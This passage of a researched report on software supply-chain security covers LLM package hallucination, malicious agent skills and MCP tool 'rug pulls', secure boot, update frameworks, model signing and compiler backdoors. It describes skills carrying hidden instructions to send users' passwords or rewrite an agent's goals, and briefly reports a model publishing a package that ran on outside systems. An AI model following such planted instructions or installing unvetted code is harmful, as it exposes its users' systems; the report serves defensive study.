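| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The best commercial model in the earlier study had a rate of 3.59%, so the leading models had barely improved. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the others. Smaller open models can be far worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion weights invented 39.2% of its package names, and that all eight models tested invented some. A machine with limited computing power is more likely to run a model of that size.

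All five of the models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The registries block or reserve some of these names, so not all of them are available. An earlier version of the study counted 127, but Churilov corrected the total after checking the live registries and finding that some of the names were correct names for parts of real packages.

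Attackers do not seem to be rushing to register these names. Of 2,282 invented names, only 25 had been registered about six months later. At least one of the 25 contained malware, but others may belong to researchers or defenders. If the models suggest registered names as often as the others, about 3 in 10,000 code samples would contain an invented name that someone registered within six months. However, an attacker would choose the names suggested most often and could easily raise that figure. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malware before the registries removed it.

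Churilov tested models writing code, not agents that can search a registry before installing. An agent could look up each name, but this would only show that a package with that name exists. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the wrong names from small models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. People often make such mistakes too. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) notes that one PyPI package was downloaded about 1.8 million times in a month despite its instructions to install scikit-learn instead. The same study found that commercial coding agents, tested on real registries, run the install command without inspecting the package's contents.

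A model can also supply the malicious package. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that a package one of its models had published had run on 15 outside systems.

Some security tools intercept the install command and block any package listed in a malware database. They miss malicious packages that nobody has reported yet. *YUL* (2026) describes an earlier check, made when the agent writes a package's name and version into a project's list of requirements. The earlier check matters because other programs may later install packages from that list without the agent running an install command. *YUL* also blocks outdated versions, which can have known security holes even when the package is genuine. For a machine that controls motors or valves, it makes sense to be stricter and let the agent install only the exact package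 versions on a list that somebody has checked.

### Malicious skills in agent marketplaces

Skills are add-ons that teach an agent how to do a particular job. A skill is usually a file of written instructions, sometimes with a few programs. Both can be dangerous, since the agent may follow the instructions and run the programs with all of its user's permissions. A scanner that examines only the code will miss an instruction in plain English to send the user's passwords to a stranger.

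For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. An automated search flagged 4,287 as suspicious. They ran each of these in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and recorded what it did. They then inspected the skills that misbehaved and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of those collected. One of the malicious skills, presented as a calculator, gave an outsider control of the user's computer.

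The real number of malicious skills could be higher, because Liu and colleagues did not run the 94,093 skills that their search did not flag. The count also doesn't show how many people installed each one. One attacker produced 54.1% of the malicious skills, mostly by imitating well-known brands, so a single campaign can change the rate considerably. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

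Security companies have published larger counts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites one company's count of at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, by early February 2026. Twelve accounts uploaded them, and one of those accounts uploaded 677. Publishing a skill there required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, so an attacker could flood the marketplace with little effort. The count is the company's own, however, and doesn't measure what share of all skills were malicious.

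Approving a skill may lead to further installations that the owner never sees. Of 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A few large campaigns account for many of them, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) notes that a harmless-looking skill can contain instructions for the agent to download a malicious one. A check of the first skill might find nothing wrong. Some skills in *MalSkillBench* rewrote the agent's standing instructions, including its goals, which could affect its later work on unrelated tasks.

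Agents are not yet good at protecting themselves. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. When the researchers told it to look for danger and refuse unsafe projects, it refused 69%, a large gain, but it still accepted nearly a third.

### Tools that change after approval

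An agent can also use tools that run on someone else's computer. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The tool's server sends a description of the tool, which the agent's software adds to the model's input. Whoever edits the description can therefore influence the agent without changing any file on the user's machine.

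A provider can get approval for a harmless tool and then change it, a trick known as a rug pull. In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a user approves a program called Daily Wallpaper, and the provider later changes it to search the user's documents for financial information and upload them. The name and version number stay the same, so nothing triggers a new approval request. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that MCP software does not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

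Changes of this general kind are common, though most are probably innocent. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) analysed all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, something changed while the identifiers stayed the same. In 4.2%, or 370 servers, the address moved to a different host. The record would look the same whether a company switched hosting provider or a criminal took over the server, so these figures measure how often approval goes out of date and cannot show how often attacks occur.

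The registry does not record the definitions of individual tools, so Kraishan could not count changes to them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared tools across successive releases of a smaller set of servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

A hash can deal with part of this problem. When the user approves a tool, the agent's software stores a hash of the tool's full description, and if the hash later changes, the software asks for approval again. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed tool descriptions for 89 days, recommends tying approval to the content and regularly rechecking every tool. Rechecking only the tools that have changed before would miss too many changes.

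A tool's description can stay the same while the program behind it changes. If the program runs on a computer the agent has no access to, the agent cannot compute a hash of it to detect the change. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a partial solution, which is to send the tool the same test requests at intervals and compare the answers. Over 24 hours, 4 of 59 tools gave answers that differed by more than their normal variation. Three of the four belonged to a weather server, whose answers ought to change. A malicious tool could also answer the test requests correctly and misbehave only on real ones.

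For a tool that can move a robot or open a valve, the owner can avoid much of this uncertainty by running an approved copy of the server on her own computer. She can then check the hash of its files, which change only when she installs a new version.

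## How does a machine check software before running it?

A robot has to check its own software each time it starts, because nobody compares hashes by hand every time. Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot has finished version 6 of its control program. To get from the programmers' computers to controlling the robot, the update goes through eight steps, each of which stops a different attack or accident.

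| Step | What happens | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Two servers separately turn the same source code into an installable file | Malicious code added on one server |
| Hash | The maker computes a fingerprint of the file | Unnoticed changes, if the attacker cannot replace the fingerprint too |
| Sign | A second employee reviews the release and signs it | A release by an outsider or a lone developer |
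| Distribute | The robot downloads the file and a signed, dated statement of the latest version | Hiding a newer version from the robot |
| Check | The robot tests the signature, version number and hardware model | Forged files, old versions and files for another machine |
| Install | The robot writes the new version to a spare memory slot | A power cut or faulty file that leaves the robot unable to start |
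| Restart | Secure boot checks each stage before running it | Changes to the stored software after installation |
| Report | The robot sends a signed statement of what it is running | A robot that runs the wrong version without anyone knowing |

Programmers read source code, but the robot runs a file that a build server produces from it. An intruder on that server can add code that isn't in the source code. If a second server, run by different people, produces a file with the same hash, the intruder would have had to tamper with both servers to add code. The comparison works only when the same source always produces the same bytes, which takes some care to arrange.

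*An Efficiency Firmware Verification Framework for Public Key Infrastructure with Smart Grid* (2025) describes a design for updating devices such as smart meters in which different people write and sign the firmware. A developer uploads new firmware to a signing website, and an administrator reviews, approves and signs it. Someone who steals the developer's password can upload a malicious file but still needs the administrator to approve and sign it.

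A signature covers the file itself, so a machine can check the file however it arrives. Uptane, a standard for securing vehicle updates, gives the example of a carmaker that sends USB sticks to owners after a faulty keyless entry device locks them out. A car can check those files as strictly as files from the mobile network. However, a signature cannot stop an attacker from blocking delivery.

### Secure boot and the root of trust

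The robot checks an update's signature during installation. That check cannot detect whether someone later rewrites the flash memory through a service port, which Huang and colleagues reported was possible on the Unitree Go2. Secure boot repeats the check every time the robot starts.

When the power comes on, the processor first runs a short program in read-only memory, the boot ROM. This program uses the maker's public key to check the signature on the next stage, the bootloader. If the signature is valid, the bootloader runs and checks the operating system, which then checks the control program. If a check fails, the sequence stops. An attacker who alters the control program therefore also has to alter the operating system that checks it, then the bootloader, and finally the boot ROM, which nobody can rewrite.

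The boot ROM and the public key are the robot's root of trust. No earlier software can check them, so the designers have to make them physically hard to change, often by burning the key or its hash into the chip at the factory.

In vehicles, a hardware security module often checks the software. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) describes it as a part of the processor chip that stores keys and performs cryptography in isolation from the main program. Even an intruder who controls the main processor should not be able to read the secret keys.

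Mistakes in a permanent root of trust are also permanent. Medam and Bruce expect vehicles to stay in use for 10 to 20 years. If somebody breaks the signature algorithm or finds a flaw in the boot ROM during that time, the maker may have no way to replace the faulty part.

Secure boot checks software only as it starts, so it would miss a change in working memory, such as the one TRITON made. It also covers only the files that the designers chose, which may not include the speed limit or the model weights.

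### Refusing old versions

The signature on version 4 of a robot's software stays valid after the maker finds a security hole in that version. Rollback protection deals with this by storing the lowest version number the robot may accept. Once the stored number is 5, the robot refuses version 4. The version number is part of the signed data, so an attacker cannot relabel version 4 as version 6 without invalidating the signature.

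The stored number needs protection too. If it sits in ordinary flash memory, an attacker can copy the memory while the number is 4, wait for the update, and write the old copy back. Some devices store the number in fuses in the chip, which can only change in one direction, and others use a protected area of the flash memory that accepts only authenticated changes. *Keyless Entry* (2025) reports that this protected area can also be attacked. In 2024, Fukami and colleagues lowered a version counter stored there and returned a wiped Android device to its state before the wipe. The attack in *Keyless Entry* uses electromagnetic pulses, which require equipment right next to the chip, so it suits someone with physical access to the device better than a remote attacker.

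Rollback protection can make it harder for a maker to undo a faulty update. The Jeeps recovered from theirs by returning to the previous version, which strict rollback protection would have blocked. The maker would have had to sign the old code again under a higher version number.

### A spare slot for failed installations

A robot that loses power halfway through an installation may end up with half of version 5 and half of version 6 and fail to start. To avoid this, designers can give it two memory slots. Version 5 keeps running from slot A while the robot writes version 6 to slot B and checks it. The robot then restarts from slot B. If version 6 passes a self-test, the robot keeps using it. If it crashes, say, three times in a row, the bootloader switches back to slot A.

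The robot should raise its lowest permitted version only after the self-test. If it does so during installation and version 6 then fails, the robot will reject version 5 as too old and have nothing left to run.

Two slots take twice the storage, which small controllers may not have. Uptane recommends that a controller without enough storage first save a copy of its working software elsewhere, such as on a larger computer in the same car. It also suggests waiting for a safe moment to install, for example when the car is parked.

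Automatic recovery is only as good as the self-test, and a test at start-up alone could have missed the Jeep fault.

### Attestation

Secure boot can stop a robot from running altered software, but it does not inform the fleet's operator. Attestation gives the operator a signed report of the software on the robot. As the robot starts, each stage computes a hash of the next one and stores it in protected memory. The operator's server then sends a random number, and a protected part of the chip signs the stored hashes and the number together. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an old report. The server compares the hashes with its list of approved versions, and it could refuse to give work to a robot that has missed an update.

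*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) distinguishes between checks that a device enforces on itself, as in secure boot, and attestation, which lets someone outside the device judge its state. Attestation needs one trusted part to measure the software, another to store the measurements and another to report them. An intruder who controls any of these parts may be able to hide that the robot has been compromised.

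Attestation can limit the damage when rollback protection is missing. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an AMD server processor that accepts old versions of an early part of its start-up code, including one with a serious flaw. The boot ROM is permanent, so AMD cannot fix this on chips it has already sold. But the chip derives the key for signing its attestation reports partly from the version number of that code, and AMD raised the number in a later release. An attacker can still run the flawed version, but the processor then gets that version's key and cannot compute the newer one, so its reports cannot pass as coming from the newer code.

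### Why one signing key is not enough

All these checks depend on the maker's private key, so stealing it exposes the whole fleet. If the maker loses its only copy, it can no longer update the robots.

A threshold rule reduces both risks. The maker gives three people a key each, and the robots accept an update only if at least two of them have signed it. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others. The rule fails if he gets exactly two keys or all three. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is:

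P = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

That is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key.

Requiring all three signatures would protect even better against theft, but then losing one key would stop all updates. The next table assumes that each key also has a 5% chance of getting lost, again independently.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign an update | Chance that the maker cannot |
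|---|---|---|
| 1, with only one key | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

These figures come from multiplying the probabilities for separate keys, which is correct only if the thefts are independent. If the maker stores all three keys on one server, a thief who breaks into it gets all of them. If the chance of a break-in is 5%, the rule also fails with probability 5%, and the extra keys give no added protection against theft.

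Even a small chance of losing all three keys together raises the risk. Suppose each key still has a 5% chance of being stolen overall, but there is a 1% chance that the thief breaks into a backup server with copies of all three. If he doesn't, his chance of stealing each key separately is about 4.04%, which gives him a 0.48% chance of getting at least two. His total chance of getting at least two is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0048, or about 1.5%, double what it would be without the shared backup.

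Keys stored on separate servers can still share a weakness. For example, three people may keep their keys on the same model of device, which may have a flaw, or one administrator may have access to all their computers. Similar caution applies to the secret keys that some carmakers share with the controllers in their cars. Advice that accompanies Uptane suggests keeping these keys on an isolated server, away from the vehicle database, and allowing that server only to check a controller's report and encrypt an update for that controller.

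### How The Update Framework divides authority

The Update Framework is a public specification for securing software updates. Work on it began in 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install software on Linux computers. The specification sets thresholds and also gives different keys authority over different statements. Each kind of authority is called a role.

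| Role | What its signature confirms | Where the key belongs | What a thief could do with enough keys for this role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys each role uses, and how many must sign | Offline | Give every role his own keys and take over the system |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of approved files | Offline | Approve a malicious file, though delivering it also takes the snapshot and timestamp keys |
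| Snapshot | The current version of every list of approved files | Offline if possible | With the timestamp key as well, combine lists that never belonged together |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | Online | Hide new updates |

An offline key stays on a device with no network connection, so somebody has to fetch it to sign anything. That is practical for a release every few weeks, but the timestamp needs a new signature far more often, so an automated server holds its key. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that keeping the timestamp separate from the snapshot lets the snapshot key stay offline. An intruder who takes over the server therefore gets only the timestamp key, which belongs to the least powerful of the four roles.

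The robot leaves the factory with the public root keys. To look for an update, it first downloads the small timestamp file. If this points to a new snapshot, the robot downloads the snapshot, then the list of approved files, and finally the update itself. At each stage it checks the signatures and refuses any version older than one it has already seen. The snapshot stops an attacker from combining new navigation software with an old list of motor-drive firmware, even if both have valid signatures.

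Each signed statement has an expiry date. Suppose the timestamp lasts 24 hours, and an attacker who controls the warehouse's network keeps sending Monday's copy, which points the robot to version 5. When the maker releases version 6 on Tuesday, the robot receives no notice of it. By Wednesday the copy has expired, so the robot can report that it has no current information, and the attacker can no longer hide that the update is blocked. This works only if the robot's clock is correct, because an attacker who can set it back to Monday can make the old statement look current.

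If a thief steals fewer root keys than the threshold, the other holders can sign a new root statement that removes the stolen keys. If he steals enough to meet the threshold, safe recovery is nearly impossible, according to The Update Framework, because he may already have installed malware that blocks any correction. The maker would then need another way to reach the machines, such as sending technicians.

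Google's Fuchsia operating system uses the framework with some changes, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*.

### How Uptane adapts the framework to vehicles

A car contains many controllers from different suppliers, and some have too little memory or computing power to run every check. Each vehicle also needs a combination of software that suits its parts. Uptane addresses this by dividing authority between two repositories, each with its own root, targets, snapshot and timestamp roles.

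The Image repository holds the approved software, and people control it and change it fairly rarely. The Director repository, which is mostly automatic, selects what each vehicle should install. A car sends the Director a signed list of the software on its controllers. The Director looks up the car in a private database, works out which versions are compatible and signs a set of instructions for that car. One of the car's computers, the Primary, then checks that both repositories list the same size and hashes for every file.

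The Director has to sign instructions on demand, so its keys are online and more exposed to theft. An intruder who takes over the Director can send a car only software that the Image repository also lists, but could still withhold updates or choose approved versions that don't work together. Uptane recommends that the Image repository also sign a release number, which stops the intruder from choosing an older version, and a hardware identifier, which stops the intruder from sending a door controller's software to the brakes. An intruder who controls only the Image repository can approve a malicious file, but the Director will not instruct any car to install it.

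The Primary checks all the statements from both repositories and passes the software on to the other controllers, which should perform the same full check if they can. At a minimum, each must check the time, the Director's signed file list and the hash of the new software. A controller that does only this minimum depends on the Primary to detect that the Image repository never approved a file, so a thief with the Director's keys would have to compromise the Primary as well.

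After an installation, each controller signs a report containing the hash of its new software and any attack it detected. The Director can then detect whether a car received only part of an update. These reports are weaker than attestation if ordinary software on the controller can use the signing key, because malicious software could then sign a false report.

Uptane's scope excludes both physical tampering with controllers and malicious code in a package that a supplier has properly signed.

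### Signing an AI model

A trained model is often a folder containing the weights, a configuration file and, for a language model, a tokenizer that splits text into pieces the network can process. If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's configuration, and every signature would still be valid.

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification uses one signature for the whole folder. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with several technology companies. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of its software in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the format that June.

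The signing program computes a hash of every file in a model, writes the hashes in a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. To check the model, the user's program first checks this signature, then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the manifest. The signature is in a separate file, so the method works for any model format.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends checking a model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it. It also suggests that model hubs could reject folders containing files that the manifest does not list. Otherwise an attacker could leave the signed weights untouched and add a malicious pickle file beside them.

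A company can sign the manifest with an ordinary private key or use Sigstore, a service that leaves no long-lived key for a thief to copy. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signer proves their identity through an existing login and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A log records the signature and the certificate, so a company can discover that an employee has released a model in its name without permission. However, someone who takes over the login can still sign a model, and the log helps only if the company reads it.

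NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company that uses OMS. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac and colleagues thank contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Red Hat, but these companies may have contributed to the specification without signing their own models. The developers designed the signing software so that hubs such as Hugging Face could build it in.

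Users have to do the checking themselves. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) confirms that NVIDIA signs its models, but reports that checking them on download "remains manual" in systems that run models on servers. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the model, its signature and the public certificate from NVIDIA's own service, so someone who controlled that service could replace all three. A robot maker can avoid this risk by getting the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and storing it.

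The time a check takes is another obstacle. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports up to 26 seconds for a language model with 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A warehouse might accept such a delay once a day, but not every time a robot restarts in a busy aisle.

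Checking less often can miss tampering. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models, which a check at download would not have caught. Even a model that passes the check can change before it runs, because the main processor usually computes the hash and then copies the weights to a graphics processor.

Gan and Ghodsi compute the hash on the graphics processor, after the weights arrive there. Their program splits the model into blocks, hashes many of them at once, and combines the results in pairs until one hash remains. It authenticated models up to 269 times as fast as a conventional program on the main processor. Because the model is split, when one block changes the program can recompute only that block's hash and the few hashes that depend on it.

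Robots with little memory often use compressed models, which store each weight less precisely. Compression changes the numbers, so the original maker's signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that someone other than the original maker usually publishes the compressed copy. That publisher can sign it, but the signature does not prove that the copy came from the original weights. The paper proposes that the publisher sign a record of the exact inputs and settings, so that anyone can repeat the compression and compare the results. For one published model, the researchers repeated an earlier conversion step from the maker's weights and got a bit-for-bit identical file.

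### How many machines perform these checks?

Recent measurements are few and mostly cover small or unusual groups of devices. Medam and Bruce describe secure boot as one of the most widely adopted uses of hardware security modules in vehicles. Their description is informed opinion about the industry, not a measurement of the share of cars on the road whose controllers would refuse altered software.

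*Hello Again* (2026) tested whether nine computers could detect a rollback, in which an old copy of the data that their built-in security module keeps in flash memory is restored. Seven detected it. The other two, both AMD desktops whose flash chips lacked a protected counter, did not. The experiment restored old data rather than old firmware, and nine computers are too few to estimate a rate. It does show that computers with the same kind of security module can differ in whether they detect a rollback, depending partly on the flash chip. A robot maker who chooses a cheaper chip could lose the protection without changing any software.

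*Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) used information on 200 internet-connected devices to compare how their firmware providers handle updates. It found stark differences between open-source and commercial providers, with the commercial ones offering more automated and secure updates. The study looked at providers' update practices, so its findings don't show whether a device with documented rollback protection could still accept an old version in use.

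A device can also have a check that nobody has switched on, like the signature check on the Hitachi controllers in Poland. A survey that counts features would record those controllers as protected if their firmware was recent enough. Similarly, the number of AI models NVIDIA has signed does not show how many customers verify them.

A better measurement would be to sample machines as their owners actually run them and try to install three harmless files on each: one with no signature, one signed with the wrong key, and one old but genuine release. The owner of a robot fleet could do this on a single machine in an afternoon, provided she can restore it afterwards.

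## What does a valid signature fail to prove?

A valid signature shows that the holder of a private key approved a file and that nobody has altered the file since. It does not show that the file is safe, a point that *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) makes about firmware.

Someone may have corrupted the program before the maker signed it. The machine may contain parts whose software nobody checks, or it may run a converted copy of the signed file. The machine's memory may change after the check, and sometimes the maker wrote the harmful code. A stronger signature algorithm would not fix any of these problems.

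### Thompson's corrupted compiler

A compiler on the build server translates source code into the machine code that the processor runs. A robot maker who reads every line of her source code before signing still relies on the compiler to translate it faithfully. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explains in three stages how someone can rig a compiler to mistranslate code.

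Thompson's argument starts with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. His solution stores most of the program's text as data and uses it twice, once to print the data itself and once to print the rest of the program. Such a program can also carry any amount of extra code, which it copies too.

Next, Thompson shows that a compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source code. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose its programmers want it to recognise the symbol \v as a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler cannot interpret \v, so they first write the number 11 in the new compiler's source code. Once they have compiled and installed that version, they can replace the 11 with \v, because the installed compiler translates \v as 11. Every later version inherits the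 number, although it no longer appears in the source code.

Thompson then used both ideas for an attack. He added a rule to the compiler so that whenever it recognised the source code of Unix's login program, it inserted a secret password that let him log in as any user. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this rule, so he added a second one. Whenever the compiler recognised its own source code, it inserted both rules into the new compiler. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both rules from the source code. After that, a programmer could read the source code of the login program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, recompile both, and still get a login program that accepted the secret password.

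A compiler could leave out the instruction that makes the warehouse robot stop for a person. The maker would sign the resulting program, and secure boot would accept it every time the robot started.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same attack would work in other programs that handle programs, and even in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

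*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) recounts that Karger and Schell described the danger of subverted compilers in a 1974 security review of an operating system. Thompson tried his own subverted compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it, and he later said it had not left the company. In 2009, the Win32.Induc virus infected Delphi compilers, which then put the virus into every program they produced.

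### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler's dissertation shows that checking a compiler with a second compiler helps even if somebody has corrupted the second one too, as long as nobody has corrupted both in matching ways. His method, diverse double-compiling, develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

Call the suspect compiler A and its published source code s. The tester also needs an unrelated compiler, T, that can compile s. If c(s, T) means "the program that T produces from s", the test has two steps and a comparison:

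B = c(s, T)

C = c(s, B)

Is C identical to A, bit for bit?

B will almost certainly contain different machine code from A, because two compilers rarely translate a large program in the same way. But if nobody has tampered with A, both are translations of the same source code, so they should behave in the same way and produce the same output when they compile s. B's output is C, and A's output is another copy of A if its makers built it by having the compiler compile itself, as many do. In that case, C and A should match exactly.

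If A contains Thompson's hidden rules, the match fails. The rules are not in s, and T should not add them, so neither B nor C will have them. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The test exposed the corruption.

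The compiler T can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code, provided that this code doesn't affect the test. To escape detection, an attacker has to corrupt both A and T, and a defender can repeat the test with more compilers, including one she has never shown to anyone. Thompson was right that nobody can avoid trusting other people's code, but with Wheeler's test the defender no longer has to trust any single supplier completely. As with signing keys on separate servers, the protection depends on how independent the compilers are.

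A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read the source code to find out whether it is malicious, which is much easier than reading machine code. A mismatch does not prove an attack, because compiler T might interpret some part of the language differently. Wheeler also found that many organisations could not regenerate their own compiled programs because they had not recorded enough about how they built them.

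### SolarWinds and reproducible builds

In 2020, intruders corrupted SolarWinds' signed Orion software without altering a compiler. Companies and public agencies use Orion to monitor their networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the malware the intruders put on SolarWinds' build server. It checked every second for a running build. When the server began to build Orion, the malware replaced one source file with a copy that contained a backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. Before replacing the file, it compared the files' hashes with expected values, probably to avoid a version mismatch that would cause an error and alert the developers.

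SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. According to Google Cloud, several compromised updates were signed between March and May 2020 and posted on SolarWinds' own update site. CISA confirms that the signature came from the company's legitimate certificate. The intruders had apparently been preparing for months. Microsoft (2020) found evidence that by October 2019 they were testing their access with harmless, empty additions to the code. A customer who checked the signature before installing Orion would still have installed the backdoor.

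Wheeler's test would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the compiler correctly translated the altered file it received. Comparing the compiled file with one from a second, clean build server could have exposed the change, provided that the build was reproducible, meaning that the same source code always gives the same bytes. That comparison would not expose Thompson's attack if both servers used the same corrupted compiler, so a maker worried about both attacks needs both checks.

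Two builds of the same source code often differ for innocent reasons. A compiler may write the time or a folder name into its output, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. According to *Lila* (2026), much of the work of finding and removing such differences was done by the Reproducible Builds project, which members of the Debian community launched in 2015. Debian is a large free operating system, and more than 96% of the packages in one of its releases now give identical results in repeated test builds, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages that fail the test can no longer move towards the next release, and neither can updates that make a reproducible package irreproducible.

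Commercial software is further behind on reproducible builds. *Kettle* (2026) notes that many companies' builds do not give the same output each time, and that a single irreproducible component breaks the guarantee for the whole product. It discusses an alternative called attested builds, in which the builder supplies signed evidence of how a program was made, but the user then has to trust whatever produces that evidence.

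Reproducibility can also be lost over time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) examined a store of free Android apps. Most successful rebuilds still matched the original apps exactly, but other rebuilds failed, mainly because a component the app needed was no longer available. A maker that expects its robots to work for 15 years should therefore archive every library and compiler it uses.

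*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that reproducible builds protect users only when independent parties rebuild the software and compare the results, and the update system warns about or blocks a mismatch. It found very few such parties. A robot maker that keeps its source code secret could still give a testing laboratory confidential access, and its robots could require the laboratory's signature as well as the maker's.

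### Malicious code inside a sensor

A self-driving vehicle may check its main computer's software thoroughly and then believe whatever its sensors report. Hallyburton and Pajic studied this problem in LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing the echoes of laser pulses. They describe three gaps in the usual protection:

- The main computer typically has secure boot, but the sensor may not, and it may have no way to prove which firmware it is running.
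- Someone at a firmware supplier can insert malicious code before the supplier signs the file.
- The signature usually covers the main firmware but leaves out calibration tables and settings, which also affect what the sensor reports.

They argue for these gaps from the way the industry builds and updates sensors, and did not survey how many sensors have them.

Engineers from the manufacturer, Ouster, helped the researchers put malicious code into the firmware of one of its sensors in a closed test environment. The study therefore shows what such code could do once installed, but gives little evidence of how easily an outsider could install it. Hallyburton and Pajic stress that they did not find a vulnerability in Ouster's commercial products.

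The code stayed inactive until it received a light signal. A LiDAR normally records the two strongest echoes of each pulse, because a pulse can clip the edge of one object and then hit another behind it. The researchers built a handheld device that imitated such pairs of echoes, with gaps of about 10 to 20 nanoseconds between them. Light travels 3 to 6 m in that time, so the pairs looked like echoes from two surfaces 1.5 to 3 m apart. The hidden code read each gap as one symbol of a password, at one symbol per rotation of the sensor, so a four-symbol password took about 0.4 seconds.

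The signal worked outdoors from 300 feet (about 90 m), indoors when reflected off walls and ceilings, and on a car passing at roughly 35 mph (56 km/h). The researchers report a selection of conditions, so their results don't establish a success rate. Ambient light outdoors occasionally triggered the code, and the window of a commercial building blocked the signal.

They then tried the attack from about 100 feet (30 m) on an autonomous vehicle with its normal driving software.

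| What the malicious code did | How the vehicle reacted |
|---|---|
| Stopped the sensor's output | Made an emergency stop |
| Added false people to the vehicle's path | Tried to steer around them, then abandoned its mission |
| Removed the echoes from a traffic barrel | Drove into the barrel |

The researchers demonstrated each effect once. The vehicle also had working cameras, but they did not prevent the collision. The driving software probably gave more weight to the LiDAR, although the researchers did not examine how it combined the two. The vehicle dealt safely with a sensor that stopped working, but it did not brake when the data falsely showed a clear road.

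Secure boot inside the sensor and attestation would both narrow the gap. Attestation would let the main computer refuse data from a sensor running unapproved firmware. The maker should also sign the calibration tables. Attestation would not catch code inserted before signing, because the firmware's hash would match that of the approved version. To find such code, the vehicle's maker would need an independent audit of the supplier's firmware.

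### Compressed models that nobody can trace

A machine may also run a converted copy of what the maker signed, such as a compressed AI model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* studied how many popular compressed models an outsider could trace to their source by repeating the compression.

In August 2026, a study examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly. For 148 of those, the source weights and any calibration data were available, and the missing information was how the compression program was built, which GGUF has no field for.

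The build of a compression program can affect the weights it produces, because compilers for different processors handle rounding differently by default. To compute a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or only once at the end. Suppose it keeps three significant digits, and a = 1.23, b = 4.56 and c = −5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the processor rounds this to 5.61 before adding c, the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. Compression programs use calculations like this to choose a scale for each small block of weights, and a tiny difference can change which scale they choose. In one model, the difference in rounding changed about 0.22% of the weights and had no clear effect on quality.

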